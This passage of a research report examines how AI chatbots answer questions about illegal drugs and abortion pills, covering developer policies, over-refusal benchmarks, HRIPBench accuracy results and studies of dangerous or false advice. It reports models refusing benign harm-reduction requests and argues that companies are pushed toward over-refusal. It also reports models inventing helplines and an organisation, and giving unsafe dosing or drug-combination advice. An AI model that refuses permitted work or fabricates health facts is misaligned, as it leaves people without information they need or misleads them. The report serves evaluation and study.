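Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine all the people who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the reply that would be the best policy for all of them. This suits drug questions fairly well, because most people who ask whether two substances are dangerous together presumably want to avoid being hurt. Anthropic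 also tells Claude to lean towards a person's autonomy when a *legal* activity endangers only that person. Taking MDMA is illegal nearly everywhere, so this passage doesn't settle how Claude should answer questions about it. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust some of its defaults, within limits. Anthropic's usage policy bans sexually explicit content and the use of Claude to trade in illegal drugs, and it requires businesses to have a qualified professional review any medical guidance they offer consumers.

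Google's guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter. Under them, the app should not produce, for example, instructions for buying illegal drugs. It also should not produce medical information that conflicts with scientific consensus, but that rule is little help with a new synthetic drug, because there is no consensus about it.

### Safe completions

Until 2025, OpenAI mostly trained its models either to comply with a request in full or to refuse it. Yuan and colleagues show how badly this could work. They gave o3, a model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise, but gave a one-sentence refusal to the other, which was phrased a little more suspiciously.

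In training GPT-5, OpenAI shifted its focus from the user's apparent intent to the content of the reply. It rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to ask whether a reply would make a harmful act materially easier. The model now learns to answer directly, to give a "safe completion" with general guidance but no operational detail, or to refuse with an explanation and alternatives. It should still decline politely if a user clearly states an intent to cause harm, such as blowing up a building.

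The reward for each reply is the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is how well the reply complies with the policy. Helpfulness can be direct, if the reply does what the user asked, or indirect, if it serves the user's wellbeing in some other way.

Suppose a user asks when to take a second dose of an illegal stimulant, and the reward for each reply is its helpfulness score multiplied by its compliance score. In this invented example, a precise schedule might score 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.3 for compliance, for a reward of 0.27. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation that the drug can take a long time to work, and that people overdose by taking more too soon, might score 0.6 and 1. Its reward of 0.6 is the highest, so training would favour it, which is a decent outcome. But if the policy counted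 the schedule as fully compliant, the schedule would earn 0.9 and training would favour it instead. The training method only finds the most helpful reply that the policy permits, so what a person who uses drugs can learn from the model still depends on how the company defines harm.

The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on safety-related subjects, with four replies to each. They compared GPT-5 with o3, and two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5's replies were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on prompts that could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose and by 10 points on clearly malicious prompts.

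They also asked people to compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Small model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The small models are better evidence about the method, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. Their safety ratings were nearly equal, so the main benefit was in helpfulness.

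The benefit for most people asking about drugs may be smaller than it appears in the table. When automated graders scored the small models, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for harmless and ambiguous ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from replacing bare refusals of malicious requests with polite ones that offered suggestions. The paper groups drugs with fraud, hacking and other illicit behaviour, so it has no separate result for drugs. The reviewers had a good record on office-type tasks, but could not be expected to spot a wrong dose in a confident reply.

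*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replies that explain a refusal and offer safer alternatives.

### How testers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a question that a model could safely answer. Paul Röttger and colleagues built the best-known early test, XSTest, in 2023. It has 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe questions. With its standard instructions, Meta's Llama 2 flatly refused 38% of the safe ones. A year later, OR-Bench used language models to write 80,000 safe prompts that look harmful, in ten categories including sexual and illegal content. OR-Bench found that the models that rejected harmful prompts most often also tended to reject harmless ones most often, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9.

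*Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports that the current models it examined get almost everything right on these classic test sets. It also found that counting refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", a common method, is unreliable. That method counted GPT-5 mini as refusing 32.8% of the prompts and Claude Opus 5 as refusing 7.0%. When other models read and judged the replies, the figures were 20.9% and 11.5%, which narrowed the gap from about 26 points to 9. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway, while Opus 5 declined in a conversational way that the search missed.

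Refusals are now rare on many sensitive subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations, and only two models refused any. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication or requests phrased as if by a clinician. Claude Fable 5 refused three, all about diseases such as Alzheimer's. Both returned an empty reply with a refusal code, which suggests that a separate classifier caused the refusals.

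A model with a low average refusal rate can still refuse nearly everything in one field. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models prompts about biological research and found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign ones. There were only 12 of these, each asked five times, but the rate stayed at 83% or higher when they were reworded. Across all the prompts, harmless or not, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% and DeepSeek R1 refused none. Developers worry about biological weapons far more than about ecstasy, so these figures provide little direct evidence about drug questions, but they show that testers need to measure each subject separately.

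Few general tests show which questions about restricted subjects models will answer. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) measured how often models failed to comply with requests in 14 categories of harm, and found the lowest rate, 47%, for specialised advice, which covers medical, legal and financial questions. The categories come from Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, which puts prostitution in the same category as sex trafficking and sexual assault. A single refusal rate for that category can't show whether a model that turns away traffickers also turns away a sex worker asking how to screen a client. HRIPBench is more useful here because Wang and colleagues counted how often models responded to drug questions specifically.

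Models from different companies also refuse differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that o3 refused outright more often than other models on sensitive subjects, whereas Claude models usually gave some explanation. A user who gets an explanation at least learns that the information exists and might be available elsewhere.

### Fewer medical disclaimers

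As language models came to refuse less, they also stopped telling users that they are not doctors. Between February and April 2025, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked 17 models 500 medical questions that patients commonly search for, putting each question to each model three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the reply explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

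The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The rate clearly fell, but the decline looks smooth partly by chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, and a single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, accounts for most of the 2024 average with a rate of 57.2%. The study also reports a fall for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the study's rates for individual models, which average about 10%.

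Answers about medicines rarely carried disclaimers to begin with, so there was little decline to measure. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its replies on mental health but to only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions. Across all models and years, the medication category had the lowest rate of the five, at 2.5%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may have paid more attention to emotionally sensitive subjects and underestimated the danger of a wrong answer about medicines.

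The study recommends that all medical replies include a disclaimer suited to the seriousness of the question. But it did not test whether disclaimers change what people do, and a sentence that appears under every answer is easy to ignore. Someone asking about MDMA would learn more from a specific statement of doubt, for example that researchers have little evidence about a particular antidepressant. The study did not count such statements, so its figures can't show whether the models became less candid about uncertainty. It also tested the models through their programming interfaces rather than the chatbot apps, where companies can add their own notices.

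### Why companies are cautious, and what caution costs

OpenAI openly says that one of its three goals for the Model Spec is to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. Cases such as the death of Sam Nelson, who had taken drug advice from ChatGPT, show that this risk is real. Many users are teenagers, and a company often cannot tell which ones. A model also answers the same question for enormous numbers of people, so a mistake that a drug worker might make once can recur thousands of times.

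*Can I Take Another Dose?* found that models make mistakes about doses, even of paracetamol and ibuprofen. A developer could reasonably conclude that a chatbot should not calculate doses of any drug. But if a model will calculate a dose of paracetamol and not of MDMA, inaccuracy alone can't explain the difference, and the company has to justify it on other grounds, such as the law or MDMA's greater danger.

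A person who is refused an answer usually still has the pills. They may ask a friend, search a forum or guess, and any of these could be worse than an imperfect reply. But companies have more reason to worry about bad advice, because a death that follows it leaves a transcript that lawyers and journalists can read, while hardly anyone will connect a death from guessing with an earlier refusal. A company that responds to the harms it can see will therefore tend to refuse too much, unless it deliberately measures the harm that refusals cause. OpenAI recognises the problem in principle, since many of the violations it illustrates in the Model Spec are needless refusals.

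More careful training can sometimes reduce both kinds of harm. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after consulting more than 170 mental-health experts about how it should respond to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update cut replies that fell short of the company's standard by 65% to 80%. OpenAI set that standard and measured the results itself. The work concerned mental health, but drug workers could write example replies and mark a model's answers in much the same way, provided the company's policy allowed the advice they would give.

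## How accurate models are about illegal drugs

The most detailed results on how accurately models answer questions about illegal drugs come from HRIPBench, a July 2025 test by Wang and colleagues. Without retrieval, most of the 11 models tested answered nearly nine in ten yes-or-no safety questions correctly, and their mistakes tended to be overcautious. They did much worse on questions that needed a number, such as a dose or a waiting time. Other studies have rated models both higher and lower, largely because they asked different questions and counted different things as mistakes.

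### What HRIPBench asks

Wang and colleagues took 86 drug profiles from DrugScience, a scientific body that David Nutt chairs, and 48 from Talk to Frank, the British government's drug information service. Another 16 came from Drugs and Me, a group of health professionals and researchers. The team also used a chart from TripSit, a volunteer project, that rates the risk of combining drugs. They left out the National Health Service because its pages are mainly about recovering from addiction, and the drug forum Bluelight because its posts were too loosely organised for software to extract facts reliably.

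Of the 2,160 questions, 1,638 are yes-or-no questions about a safety limit, such as whether it is safe to drive after taking methoxetamine, a relative of ketamine. Another 372 ask for a quantity, and 150 ask how risky it is to combine two drugs. Each model answered every question twice, once from what it had learned in training and once with three retrieved passages from the same four sources. A reply counted as valid if it followed the format in the instructions.

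| Model | Valid replies, alone | Valid replies, with retrieval | Safety limits correct, alone | Safety limits correct, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.8% | 99.6% | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.5% | 99.8% | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| o3-mini | 99.0% | 99.6% | 87.7% | 95.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-70B | 99.8% | 98.8% | 88.2% | 94.7% |
| OpenBio-70B | 95.6% | 90.6% | 59.0% | 55.1% |
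| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 97.4% | 95.9% | 88.0% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.4% | 99.1% | 86.3% | 93.3% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 99.6% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 59.1% | 81.7% | 87.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.5% | 71.6% | 83.4% | 83.1% |

No model reached 90% on safety limits without retrieval, but seven exceeded 90% with it. Extra medical training gave no clear advantage. Of the two medical models, HuatuoGPT scored about the same as the general models, and OpenBio came last because it answered "no" to almost everything. About 52% of the correct answers are "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have done nearly as well as OpenBio.

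The accuracy figures must exclude questions that got no valid reply, because Qwen3-32B scored 87.4% with retrieval despite giving valid replies to only 49.4% of the safety questions. If questions without a valid reply are counted as wrong, retrieval reduced its share of correct answers from about 79% to 43%.

Some valid replies were missing for reasons other than refusal. Gemma mostly returned nothing when a question called for a quantity, and with retrieval it gave valid replies to only 6.2% of these questions. OpenBio's valid replies on drug combinations fell from 82.7% to zero with retrieval because it produced only a placeholder for the source's name. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 also lost some valid replies on combinations, which Wang and colleagues attribute to reworded risk labels and reasoning that looped. They think safety mechanisms may explain some of the other failures.

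In Qwen3, the only model family in which the team tested the effect of size, the 32-billion-parameter version was 5.6% less accurate on safety limits than the 14-billion version, although larger models usually retain more rare facts. The larger model answered "no" to 36% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes", but 98% of its "yes" answers were right. It may therefore have retained as many facts as the smaller model but been less likely to answer "yes". This is a guess, because the team did not publish the matching figures for the smaller model. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how much retrieval helped the larger model, with a gain of 5.7 percentage points in one place and 11.6% in another.

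### Which way the errors lean

Two further scores make it possible to estimate how many mistakes went in each direction. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right. Recall is the share of questions with the correct answer "yes" that the model gets right. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 96.4% and a recall of 78.0%. If *T* is the number of times it correctly answered "yes", then

wrong "yes" answers = *T* × (1/0.964 − 1) ≈ 0.0373*T*

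wrong "no" answers = *T* × (1/0.780 − 1) ≈ 0.2821*T*

GPT-4.1 answered all 1,638 questions and got 12% of them wrong, or about 197. Based on the rates of each kind of error, roughly 23 of these were wrong "yes" answers and 174 were wrong "no" answers.

Precision was higher than recall for every model in the test, with and without retrieval, which means they all gave more wrong "no" answers than wrong "yes" answers. Retrieval mostly corrected the wrong "no" answers. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1's wrong "no" answers fell from 174 to about 92, while its wrong "yes" answers stayed at 23. Llama's wrong "no" answers fell from about 215 to 95, but its wrong "yes" answers rose from about 8 to 15.

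A wrong "no" is overcautious on only some of the questions. For the 973 that Wang and colleagues class as safety determinations, "no" means "not safe". Another 444 are about contraindications, meaning reasons not to take a drug. One of these might ask whether people with a heart condition should avoid a stimulant, and the cautious answer would be "yes". The remaining 221 check requirements, where a wrong "no" could lead someone to think a precaution is unnecessary.

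All 174 of GPT-4.1's wrong "no" answers could be among these 665 questions, though that is unlikely. The team read through the models' mistakes and found that many occurred because the models were more sensitive to risk than the sources. In other cases the model reversed the correct verdict by adding a condition such as "under medical supervision". Overcaution is therefore probably the more common fault, but the number of dangerous answers could be well above 23.

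### Doses and timings

Numbers were much harder for the models. A safety question can have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses will often be right, but a guessed dose will usually be wrong. Wang and colleagues marked each quantity four times, first requiring an exact match with the source and then allowing an error of 10%, 25% or 50%. Even when they allowed a 50% error, accuracy was often below 60%. In those cases, more than 40% of the answers were less than half the source's figure or more than one and a half times it, unless the marking software misread them.

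Retrieval improved these results, but Wang and colleagues still did not consider them adequate. This is a little surprising, because the retrieved passages came from the sources that contained the answers.

Of the 372 quantity questions, 123 are about doses, 176 are about time, such as how soon a drug takes effect, and 73 are about purity. The headline result is therefore not the share of doses that models get wrong. The marking also treats answers that are too high the same as answers that are too low. Overestimating a dose is usually more dangerous than underestimating it, but underestimating how long a drug takes to work may be worse than overestimating it, since someone who expects an effect too early may take more.

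One example from the paper shows how hard it is to mark these answers. For a question about how much ketamine produces a particular intense effect, the source gave the answer as "more than" a certain amount. The model o3-mini gave an amount a third higher and added that it was for experienced users. Wang and colleagues treat this as a serious safety risk, and it would be for someone with low tolerance, but the model's number was strictly consistent with the source. They do not explain how they scored a single number against a minimum or a range, both of which are common in drug advice because doses vary so much between people.

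### Combining drugs

For the 150 questions about drug combinations, the models had to choose from TripSit's labels, which run from "dangerous" through "unsafe" and "caution" to three kinds of low risk. Most models tended to overstate the risk, which makes it harder for users to tell the deadliest combinations from the rest.

Some models' answers also badly understated a risk. TripSit rates opioids with ketamine as dangerous because a person who passes out may choke on vomit. o4-mini's reply was that the combination presents a low risk under careful medical supervision. Hospitals do give the two drugs together, with staff on hand to protect the patient's airway, so the reply is defensible for anaesthesia, but the user had asked only whether the drugs were safe to mix. Training on far more text about supervised use than about use at home could easily produce this mistake, although nobody has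 shown that it caused this one.

Retrieval removed the severe understatements but increased the number of milder ones, and it is unclear how mild those were. Wang and colleagues define a severe understatement as a rating at least two levels too safe, but their example of a one-level error is a "dangerous" combination rated "caution". The scale they gave the models has "unsafe" between those two ratings. In some of the milder errors, the models may therefore have described a potentially fatal mixture as only unpleasant.

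The labels give each pair of drugs a single rating, regardless of the doses or the time between them. For many of the newer substances, there are no trials to check a rating against, so TripSit's volunteers presumably rely on pharmacology, case reports and users' accounts. Their chart may well be the best guide available, but a model that disagrees with it is not always wrong.

### How reliable the benchmark is

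GPT-4o-mini, one of the 11 models tested, wrote most of the answer key. It produced all 2,010 questions and answers on safety limits and quantities from passages in the source material. Wang and colleagues told it to skip anything ambiguous and to copy the sentence that supported each answer. Software can confirm that the sentence exists, but not that the answer follows from it, and the team does not describe any check by drug experts. GPT-4o-mini did no better than several other models on safety limits, so any advantage from having written the key looks small.

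The retrieval results resemble those of an open-book exam, because the retrieved passages came from the sources behind the answer key. A score of 95% means that a model can usually apply advice that someone has already written down clearly. It is weak evidence of how well the model handles drugs that the four sources do not cover. The questions also tend to name the substance, which makes the right passage easier to find. *Agentic AI for Substance Use Education* (2026) reports that when a question about "club drugs" named no substance, its retrieval system found documents on MDMA but missed those on GHB and ketamine, because the phrase did not appear prominently in them.

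HRIPBench marks an answer wrong if it disagrees with these four organisations. The same cautious answers might have scored higher if the team had taken its answer key from the DEA's website. These sources are reasonable for a test of harm-reduction advice, but they make the 88% a measure of agreement with a particular approach as well as of factual knowledge.

Wang and colleagues also scored how closely the wording of the models' explanations matched the sources, but these scores should carry little weight. On BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, GPT-4.1's explanations on safety limits scored 88.8% and OpenBio's scored 88.7%, even though one model was right 88% of the time and the other 59%. An explanation can evidently resemble the source closely even when the "yes" or "no" answer is wrong.

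Newer models have replaced all 11, and nobody appears to have published a retest on models from 2026. Current models would probably do better on safety limits, since they have stored more facts and reason more before answering. They may still get quantities wrong, since even GPT-5.6-terra did poorly on doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen. In the doctoral thesis *AI applications in supporting online vulnerable communities*, Wang (2026) concludes that language models can help people who use drugs but still need clear limits and human oversight.

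### Instructions for safer injecting

Yes-or-no questions leave out much of what people who use drugs need, such as instructions for using them less dangerously. In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked models 12 questions about wheel filters, small devices that strain particles and bacteria out of a dissolved tablet before someone injects it. Using them is associated with fewer infections. The questions covered how to use a filter, what to do if it blocks, and where to get one in Melbourne and two smaller Australian cities.

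The researchers used material from leading harm-reduction services to list the points that a full set of answers should contain. A model earned one mark for each point it got entirely right and half a mark for each it got partly right, up to a total of 60. In July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87%, ChatGPT-4o 77%, a version of DeepSeek R1 22% and Llama 4 18%.

The last two scored so low mainly because they left things out. Both refused to explain how to use a wheel filter. Missing and false points both earn nothing, so DeepSeek's score of 22% does not mean that 78% of what it wrote was untrue. But a refusal doesn't inform someone who wants to avoid an infection, so the scoring suits the purpose of the test.

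Wang and colleagues almost certainly tested this same DeepSeek model. In HRIPBench, it gave valid replies to 99.9% of the safety questions and got 88% of them right without retrieval. The HRIPBench prompts required a verdict with a brief reason and presented the task as one about harm reduction, whereas Choo and colleagues typed plain questions into a new account and wanted practical steps. The model could evidently discuss drug safety, but whether it did depended heavily on what the user asked for and how.

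When the researchers asked DeepSeek whether a wheel filter reduces the amount of drug injected, it wrongly replied that using any filter was "highly discouraged" because of infections, overdoses and blood-borne diseases. These are dangers of injecting, and a filter lowers the risk of infection. A person who believed this answer might inject without a filter.

ChatGPT-4o recommended a small syringe to reduce waste, but many tablets need more water than such a syringe holds. It also left out a step in preparing the filter. Most readers would not notice either error in an otherwise detailed and friendly answer.

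Answers about local services varied too. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini found services in both smaller cities. Llama 4 referred people in those cities to Melbourne, and DeepSeek cited American resources.

Choo and colleagues tested only four models on one narrow subject, and the two people who scored the answers knew which model had written each one. The researchers also wrote clear questions without slang and asked no follow-ups. Their results are better evidence of a large difference between models than of the exact percentages.

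### High marks and dangerous advice

Experts who read whole answers tend to rate them more generously. In *Evaluating Generative AI Responses to Real-world Drug-Related Questions*, Giorgi, Isman and colleagues (2024) collected 75 questions from recovery forums on Reddit, 25 each about opioids, marijuana and alcohol. In 2023 they put the questions to ChatGPT-4 and the smallest version of Llama 2. Seven clinicians specialising in substance use rated the answers without knowing that a machine had written them.

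Quality ratings averaged 3.92 out of 5 for ChatGPT-4 and 4.18 for Llama 2, and did not differ significantly among the three substances. Clinicians called answers "warm" and "validating", and one described ChatGPT-4 as a "great listener".

A substance-use counsellor then checked the same answers for errors. Llama 2 had invented telephone helplines and cited journal articles that did not exist. ChatGPT-4 had suggested that someone trying to stop oxycodone could take very low doses of "their previous medication", without specifying which. In several cases it did not respond to a mention of suicidal thoughts. The study shows that clinicians can rate a dangerous answer highly, especially if nobody has asked them to check the facts. It does not show how common such errors were, because the counsellor was looking for examples and did not count them.

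Giorgi and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a question changed the advice. They took a post from someone who planned to quit heroin suddenly after heavy, long-term use and asked whether it was safe to do this at home. GPT-4 rewrote the background to the question in 100 ways and answered each version in one word. It answered "yes" to 23 of them, which the researchers consider extremely dangerous advice.

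That 23% probably overstates what ordinary users would have seen. The researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to 1.5. The Recovery Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the study, notes that the default is 1.0 and that the higher setting may have produced some of the inconsistency. A one-word answer also can't include the warnings that a normal reply might. And the models seldom answered questions about illegal drugs by default, so the researchers had told them that no real person was at risk and that the research depended on a reply. The experiment is better evidence that GPT-4's advice was inconsistent than of how often it would have misled someone.

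*Artificial intelligence tools answer addiction questions accurately but lack medical nuance* (Petrova, 2026) describes a newer study that found no dangerous errors. Morgan Decker, Lea Sacca and colleagues at Florida Atlantic University asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, 14 common questions about addiction. Pairs of reviewers, each including an addiction specialist, compared the answers with national guidelines. They rated none of the answers unsatisfactory. Three were excellent, nine were satisfactory but needed minimal clarification, and two were satisfactory but needed moderate clarification.

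The questions were much easier than those in HRIPBench. They covered topics such as the signs of addiction and whether a relapse means failure, and health agencies have published plenty of clear text on these. ChatGPT drafted the list, and the researchers compared it with lists from health organisations. They acknowledge that a model may do better on questions it has phrased than on those of a distressed person. None of the questions Petrova describes is about how to use a drug more safely.

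The marking was also lenient towards omissions. The answer on withdrawal did not mention that stopping alcohol or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can be fatal without medical supervision. For someone about to stop taking benzodiazepines, that omission could matter more than all the correct information in the answer. The reviewers still did not give it the lowest grade, which they reserved for incorrect or dangerously misleading answers.

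### Why the verdicts differ

*A Scoping Review of Large Language Model Chatbot Use* (Harding, Bovopoulos and colleagues, 2025) looked for research on chatbots as a source of alcohol and drug information. It screened 243 articles published between 2019 and 2024, and only five met its criteria. Three of the five broadly supported using chatbots for this purpose, and two advised caution.

The five studies measured such different things that the reviewers could not combine their results. Only Spallek and colleagues measured accuracy. They put 22 real questions from two drug-information websites to GPT-4 and found the answers promising but shallow compared with what experts had written. The other studies rated qualities such as appropriateness, users' experience or the use of evidence. Findings on the use of evidence conflicted. In one study, 92% of ChatGPT's answers were rated fully evidence-based,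 while Spallek and colleagues thought that it relied too much on weak sources.

Of the five studies, the three with favourable verdicts were about alcohol or tobacco, and the two with cautious verdicts included illegal drugs. The reviewers do not point out this pattern. But two of the favourable studies tested purpose-built chatbots and mainly measured users' opinions of them. The studies are too few and differ in too many ways to show that models are worse on illegal drugs.

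Newer evaluations do not share a common measure. Cleveland Clinic's *When More Isn't Better* describes a study that compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 questions about opioid addiction with those of health organisations. The study measured how difficult the answers were to read and how often they contained stigmatising terms. Neither measure shows whether the medical advice was sound.

The randomness setting also matters. Giorgi and colleagues raised it to see how much answers could vary. Decker and colleagues lowered it to keep answers consistent, and Wang and colleagues set it to zero. A model that gives a dangerous answer one time in fifty will probably look safe if a tester asks only once at a low setting.

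Differences in the questions asked probably explain most of the disagreement. General questions about addiction resemble the health leaflets that are common in models' training data, and reviewers are happy with a sound summary. A question about a dose or a combination has fewer right answers, and one wrong word can reverse the advice. Good marks on general questions are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on doses and combinations, which someone about to take a drug is more likely to ask about.

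None of these tests followed a user who acted on an answer. Poison control centres and emergency departments have reported patients who followed a chatbot's advice about drug interactions, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (2026). These reports show that people act on the advice, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because someone who received a good answer and stayed well has no reason to call a poison centre.

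## How accurate models are about abortion

An abortion with pills usually involves two drugs. Mifepristone blocks progesterone, a hormone that sustains a pregnancy, and misoprostol, taken a day or two later, makes the uterus contract and empty. Researchers have studied these pills far more thoroughly than most illegal drugs, so models have plenty of sound text to learn from. Models have still made errors, including some where the evidence is clear.

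### Abortion without a clinician

Self-managed abortion means ending a pregnancy, usually with pills, without a clinician's direct involvement. It became more common in the United States after the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the federal right to abortion in June 2022. In *Automating untruths*, McMahon and McMahon (2024) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 65 questions about abortion pills and sorted about 11,000 words of answers by theme.

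ChatGPT correctly described the standard ways of taking the pills, except that it misleadingly suggested people usually swallow misoprostol or insert it in the vagina. Clinicians mostly advise against swallowing it because it works better dissolved in the mouth or used vaginally. ChatGPT also described abortion under a clinician's care as safe and effective. But it called self-managed abortion "not recommended due to the potential risks and dangers involved", and when the researchers asked about those risks, it claimed that going without a clinician makes an incomplete abortion more likely. It also wrongly suggested that the pills could cause an ectopic pregnancy, one that grows outside the womb.

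McMahon and McMahon cite research in which self-managed abortion with both drugs worked about 96% of the time, fewer than 1% of people had a serious adverse event, and complications were about as common as under a clinician's care. The best-known American study of this kind followed people who got pills from an online service that screened them first, and it relied on their own reports. Its results may not hold for someone who buys pills from an unknown seller or misjudges how far along the pregnancy is. ChatGPT's general warning was wrong, but the evidence doesn't support telling everyone that self-managed abortion is safe, either.

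A lack of training text can't easily explain the error. The World Health Organization had judged self-managed abortion safe and effective by 2015 and published guidance on it in 2020, before GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021. A filter could have removed those pages, but the model had clearly learned a good deal about the pills.

Cautious text may have outnumbered the guidance in the training data. Drug labels and clinic websites routinely describe the pills as safe "under medical supervision", and decades of public-health writing, much of it from the WHO itself, describes abortion outside the health system as dangerous. That was largely true when such abortions meant untrained people using sharp instruments. A model trained on this text could easily apply the old warning to self-managed abortion with pills.

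Safety training could also explain the error. ChatGPT repeatedly added that it could not give medical advice, and a model trained to send people to doctors will tend to present doctors as necessary. Safety training explains "not recommended" well, but it explains the specific false claim about incomplete abortions less well, unless the model produced that claim to justify advice it had already given. McMahon and McMahon tested only the finished chatbot, and comparing it with a version of GPT-3.5 that had no safety training would have helped separate the two explanations.

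The researchers also asked most questions only once, reasoning that the model's knowledge was fixed, although its answers can vary between attempts. They did not count how many answers contained an error, so the study identifies a pattern without measuring how common it was.

### Better marks for the same model

Mediboina, Badam and Chodavarapu (2024), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Information on Medication Abortion*, tested the same version of ChatGPT in October 2023 and got a much more favourable result. They asked it and Google's Bard 14 questions about abortion pills and marked the answers against advice from two American organisations that support abortion access. They checked discrepancies against guidelines for obstetricians. Both chatbots had a median score of 5 on a six-point accuracy scale, which meant "nearly all correct".

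None of the 14 questions asked about going without a clinician, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

Bard's average accuracy was 4.5, compared with about 5.3 for ChatGPT, but refusals caused nearly all of the gap. Bard at first declined five questions. It answered one when the researchers repeated it and two when they reworded them, but never answered the other two, about how to take misoprostol and what to do about a fever afterwards. The researchers scored those two as zero, and without them Bard's average rises to 5.25.

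Some of the small errors could have had consequences. Both chatbots suggested taking a home pregnancy test within about a week to check that the pills had worked. The recommended wait is at least four weeks because pregnancy hormones take longer to clear. Someone who tested early could wrongly conclude that the abortion had failed. ChatGPT also described fever as abnormal. A mild fever soon after a dose is common, but one that lasts more than 24 hours may mean an infection.

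A third study of GPT-3.5, by Michelle Xu and colleagues, covered abortion more broadly. Medical experts rated 65% of the answers acceptable but only 8% complete, according to Campaign for Accountability's *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical "Abortion Pill Reversal"* (2025). OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-3.5, and nobody appears to have tested a 2026 model on the questions from these studies. Newer audits have mostly examined which organisations chatbots recommend.

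### Changing one's mind after the first pill

In August 2025, Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog group, asked ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode, Meta AI, Grok and Perplexity whether someone can reverse the effects of an abortion pill, and whether they can change their mind after taking mifepristone. Seven of the ten answers gave the number of a helpline run by Heartbeat International, an anti-abortion organisation that promotes progesterone as a way to reverse a medication abortion. Five of those seven answers gave no other number.

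The main support for this unproven treatment is a 2018 case series of 754 patients by George Delgado, an anti-abortion doctor, who reported that 48% of the pregnancies continued. But he included only women whose ultrasound showed that the pregnancy had survived the mifepristone, and some studies suggest that up to about half of pregnancies continue after mifepristone alone. A 2023 systematic review found no significant difference between women who took progesterone and women who took nothing more after the mifepristone, though it drew mostly on poor-quality data.

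A woman who has changed her mind therefore needs to know that the pregnancy may well continue if she doesn't take the second drug, and that she should call whoever prescribed the first drug. Only one of the ten answers, from Grok, mentioned that the pregnancy may continue. Some answers mentioned that the reversal treatment is controversial. Meta AI attributed the helpline to a "National Association of Abortion Reversal", which does not exist.

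Ten answers are too few for a reliable percentage. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The first question also uses the campaigners' word, "reverse", which may steer a search towards their pages. Still, all five products gave the helpline at least once, so the problem was not limited to one company.

Campaign for Accountability attributes the errors to there being more text that promotes abortion pill reversal than text that corrects it. Extrapolating from a sample in which 30% of anti-abortion pregnancy centres promoted reversal on their websites, it estimates that more than 500 centres do so, far more than the number of medical pages that correct the claim. These products often search the web as they answer, so the centres' pages may have influenced the answers more through search results than through training. If so, a company could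 fix the problem fairly quickly by changing which sites its product uses as sources.

Laws also add to the supply of misleading text. Nine American states require doctors to give abortion patients information about reversal. Where a state prints that information in an official leaflet, a developer who favours government sources will collect the claim. The same could happen with the DEA's warnings about touching fentanyl.

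### Where chatbots send people

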